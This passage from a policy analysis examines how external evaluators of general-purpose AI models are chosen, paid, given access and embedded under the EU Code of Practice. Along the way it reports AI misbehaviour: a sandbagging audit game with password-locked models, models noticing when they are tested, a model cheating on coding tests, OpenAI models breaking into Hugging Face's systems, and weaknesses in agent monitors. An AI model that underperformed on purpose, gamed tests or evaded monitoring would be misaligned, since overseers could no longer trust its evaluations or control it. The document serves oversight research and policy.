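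The surrounding text makes it difficult to argue that every fee is forbidden. Appendix 3.5 obliges signatories to give external evaluators adequate resources, which under Appendix 3.4 include adequate staffing and budgets for computing and engineering. If any payment made an evaluator dependent, a signatory that met this obligation with money would disqualify the evaluator. Members of the scientific panel may not have a contract with any provider of general-purpose models, but the Code contains no such ban for external evaluators.

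The definition is meant to let evaluators report bad news, so the terms of payment matter as well as the amount. A bonus for a favourable result would defeat that purpose. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) also rejects any payment that depends on the findings. Even a flat fee leaves some pressure, because an evaluator that reports alarming results may not get the next contract. Bak-Coleman makes the same point about access: evaluators who want to be invited to test the next model have a reason to soften their findings about the current one. A contract that guaranteed several years of tests would ease this pressure, but it would also make the signatory a larger and steadier source of the non-profit's income.

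If the non-profit got a quarter of its budget from each of four AI companies, it might survive the loss of any one of them, so it could plausibly pass the test for each company separately. It would still depend entirely on the industry. The definition doesn't cover that dependence, because it applies only to ties with the signatory, its subsidiaries and its associates.

An evaluator could avoid the problem by refusing fees, but then it would need donors. Bak-Coleman's earlier post on the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), argues that many of them belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI safety, and that they are closely intertwined with the industry. If a donor's fortune consists largely of shares in the signatory, the evaluator's income may still depend on the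 signatory's success. The Code also leaves open whether such a donor, or a foundation set up by the signatory's founder, is an "associate".

The most defensible reading is that a signatory may pay a fee if the evaluator could afford to lose it and the payment does not depend on the result. Until the AI Office sets a limit, cautious signatories would do best to choose evaluators that get only a small share of their income from them, and to record that share.

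### A university laboratory and a government institute

The second hypothetical candidate is a university laboratory that uses computing credits donated by the signatory. If the laboratory uses the credits only to test the signatory's model, they are part of the resources that the Code requires the signatory to provide. If the credits also support its other research, the laboratory could lose that support by offending the signatory. This dependence might be financial, because the credits replace money, or operational, because the laboratory's daily work runs on the signatory's computers.

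The answer may also depend on whether the laboratory's or the university's finances count. A laboratory usually has no legal identity of its own, so the "legal person" is the university. Suppose the credits are worth €400,000 a year. Losing them would have little effect on a university with an income of €500 million, but a laboratory with a budget of €600,000 might have to stop work. Signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, so the AI Office could reasonably consider the finances of the laboratory, where the people who write the conclusions work.

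A university laboratory would probably have no trouble showing expertise. Security could be harder to show if students and other departments share its computers, and its members would have to agree to keep commercial secrets even though their careers depend on publishing.

The third candidate is a government institute that tests AI models with public money. If it takes no payment from the signatory and the signatory has no say in its management, it easily meets the core of the definition. It may rely on the signatory's goodwill for access, but so does every other evaluator. It would still need a conflict of interest policy and contractual safeguards, and the policy would matter if, for example, some of its staff were on loan from the signatory.

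The definition does not address a government's own interests. A state might own shares in the signatory, use its models in the armed forces or want a national champion to succeed. Each of these could affect the institute's judgement without making it dependent on the signatory in the usual sense. The Code does not require evaluators to be based in the EU. Like any evaluator, the institute would need experience with the particular risk. Freedom-of-information laws might limit how firmly it could promise to keep commercial secrets.

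### Accreditation as an alternative

All three candidates would have to persuade the signatory that they qualify, and the signatory would then have to persuade the AI Office. Under an accreditation system, a separate body would check evaluators once and publish the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published in September 2026, proposes such a body for accreditation and funding. It argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. The Code does not remove that problem, because signatories select their external evaluators.

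Accreditation would make the failed-search exception harder to abuse. A signatory could not easily claim that nobody was qualified if a public list named five available evaluators accredited for cyber offence. An accreditor could also inspect confidential reports and security arrangements that evaluators cannot show to every potential customer.

However, criteria based on past work favour organisations that already have customers, and formal standards may lag behind a field in which the AI Office expects its own views to change. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. An official seal could have that effect if it made a shallow test look authoritative. The accreditor would also need to be independent,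 because Bak-Coleman's criticism would apply to it too if its money and staff came from the same circles as the evaluators it assessed.

Accreditation alone would not stop a signatory from picking the most lenient accredited evaluator and paying it directly. Changing who pays would help. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. The fund would make evaluators less dependent on any single company. But if the contributing companies also chose the grant recipients, evaluators would depend on them as a group, and it is unclear whether the fund would count as an associate of each company.

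The AI Office could introduce accreditation without changing the Code, by treating an accredited evaluator as adequately qualified unless there was evidence to the contrary. Taking the choice of evaluator away from signatories would probably require an amendment, because Appendix 3.5 assumes that signatories appoint the evaluators. So far the AI Office has raised the idea of public qualification tiers only for embedded evaluators. In the November call, the European Commission asks what role these tiers could play and who could award them, and gives the AI Office as an example.

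## Giving evaluators access before release

Once a signatory has appointed an outside evaluator, it must give the evaluator enough to work with. Under Appendix 3.5, external evaluators must get "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". The details are in Appendix 3.4, which covers every team that evaluates the model, including the signatory's own. Each team must get:

- access to the model, including, as appropriate, to its internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards;
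- information, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user writes anything), relevant training data, test sets and past results;
- time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results;
- a computing budget that allows for long runs, parallel runs and repeats;
- enough staff, and engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that lower the scores artificially.

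An evaluator who lacks any of these can easily underestimate a model. Without the system prompt, for example, the evaluator may conclude that a model lacks an ability that the prompt told it not to use. An evaluator who can make only one attempt at each task will miss what the model achieves on the fifth. Training data can help prevent overestimates, because it shows whether the model has already seen the test questions.

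### What each form of access reveals

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Appendix 3.4 names five things that an ordinary user would not normally get:

- Without the helpful-only version, an evaluator may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability, and anyone who later gets round the refusals will find the ability intact.
- A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Without it, an evaluator who sees a wrong answer can't easily tell whether the model was unable to solve the problem, was declining to, or was failing on purpose.
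- Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next word, or piece of a word, before it picks one. Without them, an evaluator has to estimate how likely an answer is by asking again and again.
- Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes an input. Without them, an evaluator may miss an ability or tendency that leaves traces inside the model but not in its answers.
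- Gradients measure how much the output would change if someone slightly changed the input or the parameters. Evaluators can use them to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Without them, the safeguards may look stronger than they are.

With access to a model's logits, an evaluator can calculate the probability of one exact answer, though not of every other way of phrasing it. Repeated questioning can miss a rare answer. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer, an evaluator who asks 200 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it.

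Few tests need everything on the list. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), Tlaie and Farrell sort tests by the access they require. An evaluator can pose as an attacker and try to get past the safeguards using only inputs and outputs, but needs gradients to look for a backdoor, a hidden phrase that changes how the model behaves.

Appendix 3.2 lists fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples) among the ways to bring out a model's full abilities, but Appendix 3.4 does not mention it. Fine-tuning may be the most useful tool against a model that underperforms when tested. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested this in a contest between two teams of researchers. One team trained five models. Two of them did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless decoys with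 odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The other team acted as evaluators and had to identify the underperforming models.

In the first phase, the evaluators had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three decoys. The probes worked better than reading transcripts, but the decoys' odd habits also triggered them. In the second phase, the evaluators had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct example answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But training sometimes improved the decoys too, and the evaluators still classified only two of the five models correctly.

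This result is better for the Code's purposes than it sounds, because an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could become needs to see its full performance but doesn't have to prove that it was deliberately underperforming. But the contest involved only one team of evaluators, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms because of its own goals might be harder to correct than one trained to respond to a password.

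### How much "adequate" requires

The Code does not define "adequate" in its glossary, but the wording around the term narrows its meaning. Access must be adequate for evaluations that meet Appendix 3. Those evaluations must use at least state-of-the-art methods to bring out the model's abilities, match what the relevant attackers could do, and test the safeguards under attack. An evaluator can therefore argue for the access needed to match those attackers. For example, if customers will be able to fine-tune the model, criminals will be able to as well, so an evaluator who cannot fine-tune it is testing against a weaker attacker than the real one.

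The words "as appropriate" give the signatory more discretion. They apply to the whole list of activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and versions with fewer safeguards, so the signatory doesn't automatically have to provide any of these. Because "appropriate" means suitable and necessary, a signatory could refuse to provide gradients on the ground that the planned test works without them. The text also qualifies the helpful-only version with "if it exists", so a signatory that never made one probably doesn't have to make one for the evaluator. It would still have to consider offering whichever version has the fewest safeguards.

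Recital (a) limits that leeway by acknowledging that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A signatory that gives only black-box access to a model that might be dangerous will therefore find that choice harder to justify. The Model Report must also describe the access and resources that the internal and external teams received, although the external evaluators can send their part directly to the AI Office instead. The Code does not expressly require equal treatment, but a signatory whose own staff needed activations to assess loss of control would struggle to explain why outsiders could do without them.

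Developers tend to start from the least access an assessor needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and asking them to show that they can handle privileged access before they get it. For tests that assessors design themselves, the Forum says a representative version of the model and existing documentation may be enough, and that a version with limited safety training may help. This is technically compatible with the Code, since the minimum necessary for a state-of-the-art evaluation could be a great deal. The Forum also wants clearer guidelines on which access suits which kind of assessment.

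The AI Office could supply such guidelines. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter urged the Office to keep adding guidance on how to comply. The Office's July 2026 workshop was about who may evaluate a model, not access.

### The proposed Access Levels

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to specify what appropriate access would mean in practice. They distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it, each of which a company can vary independently.

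Model access can be black-box, grey-box (a limited view of the internals) or white-box (full access to activations and gradients, and free choice of how to fine-tune). Companies can also disclose information about the model's training data, planned deployment, internal evaluations and safeguards, each at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive level. For internal evaluations, a company making a minimal disclosure might only confirm that its own results do not contradict the evaluator's. A substantial disclosure would explain the company's methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and a comprehensive one would include full reports and transcripts.

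Charnock and colleagues then combine these into three Access Levels, each including the levels below it. They match the levels to three standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate": best practice (the methods providers accept as best), the state of the art (which goes beyond best practice) and more innovative methods (which go further still).

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
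| Access to the model | Inputs and outputs, chains of thought, helpful-only versions, versions saved during training, safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning, probabilities of each word, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Full activations, gradients and logits, custom training goals, direct access to the filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, details of safeguards | Tool configurations, run settings, detailed test methods | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
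| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, releases that depend on the results |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

The levels are based on published evaluation reports, existing standards, research on openly available models and discussions with experts. Charnock and colleagues ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that companies may privately give more access than is publicly documented. Co-author Alejandro Tlaie works at Pour Demain, one of the nonprofits that complained to EU leaders about how the rules rely on providers' own declarations.

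Charnock and colleagues' suggestion that Level 1 is the minimum under the Code seems too lenient on signatories. They acknowledge that evaluators at this level will probably find only obvious vulnerabilities. External evaluations have to meet Appendix 3.2, which calls for at least state-of-the-art methods, so Level 2 is the more natural starting point for a specified risk. Level 1 might be enough if the model is so weak that simple tests can rule the risk out. Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies, though their evidence combines separate precedents, such as one company allowing fine-tuning and another sharing details of its safeguards.

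Level 3 has the opposite problem. Appendix 3.4 names activations and gradients, yet the paper places full access to them beyond the state of the art. The paper reports no known case, as of January 2026, of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model, so its evidence that these methods find more comes from openly available models. A company could cite the paper to treat Level 3 as optional, but the appendix's drafters evidently expected evaluators to need such access at least sometimes.

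The labels can also mislead because different papers define them differently. Charnock and colleagues count a helpful-only version as black-box access and fine-tuning as grey-box access, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts both in a separate "outside-the-box" category, alongside source code and internal documents. A contract for "black-box access" could therefore leave it unclear whether a helpful-only version is included, so it would be safer to list the specific items.

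### Is deeper access worth the risk?

Deeper access gives evaluators more ways to find a danger before release, while the company can still address it. It can also prevent false alarms, because an evaluator with more context and time can check a surprising result. Outsiders who have seen how a company tested its model can also confirm its safety claims.

Companies have reason to worry about leaks. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and studies its filters will have a record, useful to an attacker, of what the model can do and how to get round its safeguards. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to prepare a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

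Access could also help someone steal the model itself. Researchers have shown that the probabilities a model gives to each word can reveal details of its architecture. Access to activations and gradients makes reverse engineering even easier, and in extreme cases might let someone recover parameters.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks. Their main safeguard is an interface that lets evaluators run deeper tests while the parameters stay on the company's servers. They also suggest accounts that expire automatically, logs of who did what, non-disclosure agreements and supervised reading rooms for sensitive documents. Some of the more ambitious tools, such as secure enclaves, are not ready. Enclaves protect data while a computer processes it, but they require all parties to be online at the same time. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluations on the company's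 premises but considered them unfeasible in March 2025.

All of this takes staff time, and the engineers who can build a secure interface may be busy with the release. A dedicated contact person and standard terms would reduce the work. Charnock and colleagues also point out that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, which suggests that the benefits may outweigh the burden. But companies that volunteer can choose how much access to give, so their participation is weak evidence of whether Level 3 would be worth it to them.

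The security objections apply much more to some forms of access than to others. Chains of thought and helpful-only versions expose little about the parameters, and the main danger is in the outputs, which a careful evaluator can protect. Fine-tuning through an interface also keeps the parameters on the company's servers, and the contest run by Taylor and colleagues suggests that it can reveal abilities that evaluators miss when they only question the model. Gradients and full activations carry more risk, and there is less evidence of their value for closed models. A signatory could reasonably reserve them for cases where easier tests have left real doubt.

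### Security measures and background checks

Under Appendix 3.4, a signatory considers security risks when deciding how much of this heightened access is adequate, and it must put appropriate protections in place for the evaluation. Security can therefore justify giving less access, but that justification would be weak if the signatory had not tried any protections.

Appendix 4.3 describes how to protect unreleased parameters from people who can reach them through software. Signatories should authorise only those who need access, use multi-factor authentication and have a security team review the software. The appendix also suggests limiting how much output anyone can get from the model in a given time, because large volumes can help someone steal the parameters. Appendix 3.2 suggests adapting such limits so that evaluators can test the model properly. A signatory can follow both suggestions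 by giving evaluators a higher limit than other users and monitoring the total volume.

An evaluator's right to adequate access is "without prejudice to" Appendix 4.4, point 1. That provision calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased parameters or to the systems that control access to them. An evaluator who works on the company's own machines would probably need a check, while one who only sends questions through an interface normally would not. Access to gradients is a borderline case, because gradients are not parameters but may help to reconstruct them.

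The Code does not specify what a background check must cover, how long it may take or what happens if someone fails it. A signatory could use a slow or intrusive check to keep an unwelcome evaluator out. But Measure 6.2 lets signatories replace a listed security measure, such as these checks, with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment also does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

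### Keeping the company out of the test data

Signatories may not store or analyse external evaluators' inputs to the model, or the outputs they get, without the evaluators' express permission. The Code presents this rule as a way to protect the evaluation's integrity. A company that kept the test questions could train its model on them, and the next evaluation would then measure how well the model remembered them. The company could also spot bad results early and prepare a rebuttal before the evaluators had finished their analysis.

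The rule complicates security because companies normally monitor their models for misuse, and they would most want to monitor a helpful-only version. The ban covers only inputs and outputs, so a signatory can presumably still record who connected, when, and how much computing power they used, but it would need permission to read the exchanges.

Evaluators will sometimes want to give that permission. An evaluator might share selected transcripts, for example, because the company's engineers can hardly work out why a test failed without seeing what the model produced. If the random samples in the Model Report have to cover external evaluations, the signatory will also need the evaluators' cooperation to get those samples.

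The Code does not expressly stop a signatory from making permission a condition of access, and an evaluator who needs access might feel unable to refuse. The AI Office could object that permission given on those terms defeats the purpose of the rule, but evaluators would do better to specify in the contract which data the company may see and what it may do with them.

### A calendar for a release on 1 March 2027

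Suppose a signatory wants to release a model on Monday, 1 March 2027, and has not yet found an evaluator. It plans a public call of 20 business days, followed by 20 business days of testing, so it must open the call by 4 January. The other columns show the dates if the signatory observes US public holidays, and if it also needs 10 business days for contract talks, background checks and setting up secure access.

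| | No holidays | US holidays | US holidays and 10 days of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call opens | 4 January | 30 December | 15 December |
| Call closes | 29 January | 28 January | 13 January |
| Testing begins | 1 February | 29 January | 29 January |
| Testing ends | 26 February | 26 February | 26 February |

Even the schedule in the last column leaves no business days to study the results or add safeguards, because testing ends on a Friday and the release is the following Monday. Adding 10 business days for that work would move the start of the call to 1 December.

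The model also has to be nearly finished by the end of January. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the evaluators test something different from what the company releases. The signatory could freeze the model during the evaluation, or ask the evaluators to repeat the tests that a late change might affect.

Both 20-day periods are examples in the Code, not fixed minimums. A signatory with a standing arrangement could skip the public call and begin preparations in January. The testing time must suit the novelty of the method, so rerunning an established test might take less than 20 days and a new method might take more, although Charnock and colleagues describe the 20 days of testing as a requirement.

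A signatory that allows much less than 20 days should expect to have to explain why, particularly as evaluators often get only about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can use existing tests and basic prompting, but they usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Evaluators can do more in a short period if they prepare. The 160 person-hours in the first phase of the contest run by Taylor and colleagues are only a week's work for four people, but the evaluators had developed most of their methods beforehand.

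The AI Office may learn only after the release how much time the evaluators had. The Model Report is due by 1 March, but if the signatory qualifies to submit an interim report first, the description of the evaluators' access and resources is not due until 22 March.

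## What evaluators have received in practice and the move to embed them

A signatory makes the first judgement about what access is adequate, as AI companies already did before the Code existed. In November 2025, four months after the Code's publication, the Future of Life Institute compared the outside testing of one model from each of eight companies. Much of the evidence for this comparison comes from the companies' own documents and survey answers.

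### Outside testing in late 2025

Evaluators mostly worked through an API, an interface that lets their software send a model inputs and receive its outputs.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Pre-release snapshots | Not given | After company review and possible redaction |
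| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK and US government institutes | Helpful-only or base version | 2 to 3 weeks | Freely for tests of the released model; with company approval for earlier tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Model with safety filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Not given |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | Helpful-only or base version | More than 5 weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
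| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Helpful-only or base version | Not given | Freely after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | – | – | – |

The durations shown are the longest that any outside tester received, so most of OpenAI's nine testers may have had less than the two to three weeks listed. OpenAI's maximum is itself shorter than the 20 business days, or four weeks, that the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. xAI's longest access exceeded four weeks, and Google DeepMind's may have. Anthropic's entry gives no duration, but the UK institute's access to its snapshot began on 22 September 2025, a week before the model's release.

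None of the entries includes gradients, activations or fine-tuning. For every company that reported the deepest access it gave, that access was to a model version with fewer safeguards.

Companies also kept considerable control over the results. OpenAI had the final say on what its system card (the safety document it publishes with a model) included from outside reports. Google DeepMind paid its testers and let them choose their methods, but its own experts rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. One of OpenAI's nine testers was Microsoft's red team, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. Whether Microsoft could count as independent under the Code depends on what "associates" means, which is not settled.

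Providers came closer to the Code in how they handled test data. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai reported that they did not retain evaluators' inputs and outputs. OpenAI offered non-retention only on request and where technically feasible, while the Code makes it the default unless the evaluator agrees otherwise.

The comparison doesn't show that anyone broke the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 were on the market before 2 August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose entries are missing, may have used outside testers without disclosing it.

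### What changed in 2026

By mid-2026, at least one evaluator was getting more than access to a model's interface. For its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide for OpenAI's coding tool and written answers about the company's practices. METR detected more cheating (exploiting flaws in a test or using forbidden strategies) than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, so its measurement of the model's software skills depended heavily on how it treated those attempts.

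METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the summary before it was published. This might meet the Code's definition of independence, which does not cover publication. But the summary is weaker evidence than one OpenAI could not have blocked.

The written answers came from a questionnaire METR had developed for its *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot published in May 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all answered detailed questions about their models' capabilities, their internal use of AI and how they monitored it. The answers included information not in public documents. METR also tested internal state-of-the-art models and interviewed at least one Anthropic employee. Meta took part even though it has not signed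 the Code. A questionnaire can cover practices that model tests would not reveal, but METR had to rely largely on the companies to answer accurately.

Evaluators had no general right to any of this access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies in January 2026 granted non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers often couldn't tell what conditions a test was run under, or whether a bad result had been softened or withheld.

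The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the technology and organisation needed for the top two levels do not exist yet. The paper's lead author, Miles Brundage, runs an institute for AI auditing, so he has a professional interest in the idea.

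The Code commits signatories to giving evaluators adequate access, so their evaluators depend less on goodwill. But an evaluator that gets too little access can probably only complain to the AI Office, and the signatory can choose a different evaluator next time.

### Why evaluators want to work inside companies

Embedded evaluators usually work in a company's offices, with employee-like access to its models, systems, staff and documents. Support for embedding evaluators grew after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

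Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do serious harm while only the company is using it. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures and controls as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

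Evaluators who can examine training may also see a tendency appear before the model learns to hide it. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 model, which mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 2% of cases at one point in its training and in more than 20% later. An evaluator who saw only the final model would miss this rise and be less likely to find its cause.

METR carried out the first embedded evaluation in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described at least one as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is fairly good evidence for embedding, because a remote tester would probably have missed that weakness.

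In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days on site but needed six. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect data from the relevant infrastructure. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They were able to ask how OpenAI had assembled its data and to request a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved inadequate.

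Companies may hesitate to embed evaluators because evaluators in the office may overhear trade secrets unrelated to their work, and a court may order the disclosure of documents a company has shared with them. A US federal court, for example, made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. But working on site can be safer than deep remote access, because evaluators can use the company's own devices and nobody has to send access credentials over the internet. Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. Two short pilots support that conclusion for the monitoring of AI agents, but provide little evidence about other kinds of embedded work.

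### Three proposals from September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators employee-like access. Evaluators and researchers quickly published their own terms.

The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It has five minimum conditions:

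1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
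4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for example by suing them, and funding arrangements give evaluators confidence that their money will continue.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, except where a customer's or other third party's data needs protection.

The letter cites the Forum's earlier standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to make such conditions routine. Evaluators can use AEF-1 to disclose the terms they worked under. The early adopters the letter lists are all evaluators: Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. An evaluator that adopts the standard can show readers where a company's terms fall short but cannot make the company improve them.

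Charnock and colleagues published their white paper through GovAI three days after the letter. They want companies to start with the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and whether models behave as their developers intend. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) followed at the end of the month and deals with a narrower danger, scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer.

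| | AI Evaluator Forum | Charnock and colleagues | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff doing comparable work | Equal to that of comparable staff; the company must give a specific reason for refusing further requests | Equivalent to employees' access, deep and persistent |
| Publication | Findings and evidence, after time-limited redaction on listed grounds | Detailed reports at least every three months; evaluators state whether redactions affect the conclusions | Public reports on whether the company's safety claims hold |
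| Independence | No ownership, control, other significant business or result-based pay; protected funding | Disclosure of conflicts, rotation of staff, waiting periods before changing jobs | Builds on established practice for independent auditors |

Under its own norms, Apollo also bars staff with a financial interest in a company from taking part in evaluating it.

The three proposals agree on access partly because some of the same people were involved. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper co-wrote the white paper and signed the letter. Evaluators would also gain work and influence from embedding, so their endorsement is weaker evidence of its value than one from people with nothing to gain.

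They differ more on how to organise the work. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) would have evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the company. It lists four: training did not reward subversion, strong tests found no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it during internal use, and monitoring would detect any reasoning that led to it. If evaluators can't get the evidence to check a claim, readers can see which one remains unproven. But evaluators who work from the company's claims may miss a danger those claims don't cover. Charnock and colleagues would eventually let evaluators search more widely for unknown problems.

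They also recommend that embedded evaluations run continuously, because internal systems can change soon after a short visit ends. Until that is feasible, they suggest regular visits that last as long as the work requires, with extra visits after serious incidents or major changes. A named senior employee would answer for the company's response to the findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board. As the practice matures, the most serious of these could go to a government body.

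OpenAI published its own terms in the same month. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they cover four areas and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay is easy to defend for a security flaw that others could exploit, but harder to defend for a finding about weak management, because publication may be what prompts the company to fix it.

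### The terms OpenAI agreed in November

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced embedded evaluations with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, selected tests of whether models deceive or manipulate, many transcripts from earlier runs, and OpenAI's written arguments for its models' safety. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce describes this arrangement as "not comparable" to employee-like access.

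OpenAI approves the individual staff members and pays for computing, but Transluce takes no fee. Transluce controls its report, though OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. An independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI approved or refused, and it plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions.

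Apollo's arrangement with OpenAI is larger than METR's pilot at Anthropic. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work within OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with three for METR's pilot. Under the terms reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

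METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's first condition, that is a reason to ask what other business Goodfire and OpenAI do together.

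Critics quickly pointed out the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could deter employees who have something uncomfortable to report.

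OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The first point is fair because the Forum's letter and the white paper are only proposals. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and Transluce's description shows that OpenAI has not yet given it. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, the restrictions might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. The findings will show how much the restrictions mattered if the evaluators explain which questions they could not answer.

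### The AI Office's January 2027 workshop

The AI Office took up the subject on 27 November 2026 with a call for experts to join an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission asks applicants to submit proposals, which will be the basis for selecting participants. The AI Office will combine the proposals into a discussion document and also wants providers' views. It cites the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions and Apollo's principles as examples of what a proposal could cover.

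Besides evaluators' qualifications, the call has two main groups of questions. On access, the AI Office wants to know:

- what evaluators should see for different kinds of work, for example internal-only models, training data, logs of internal use and incident records;
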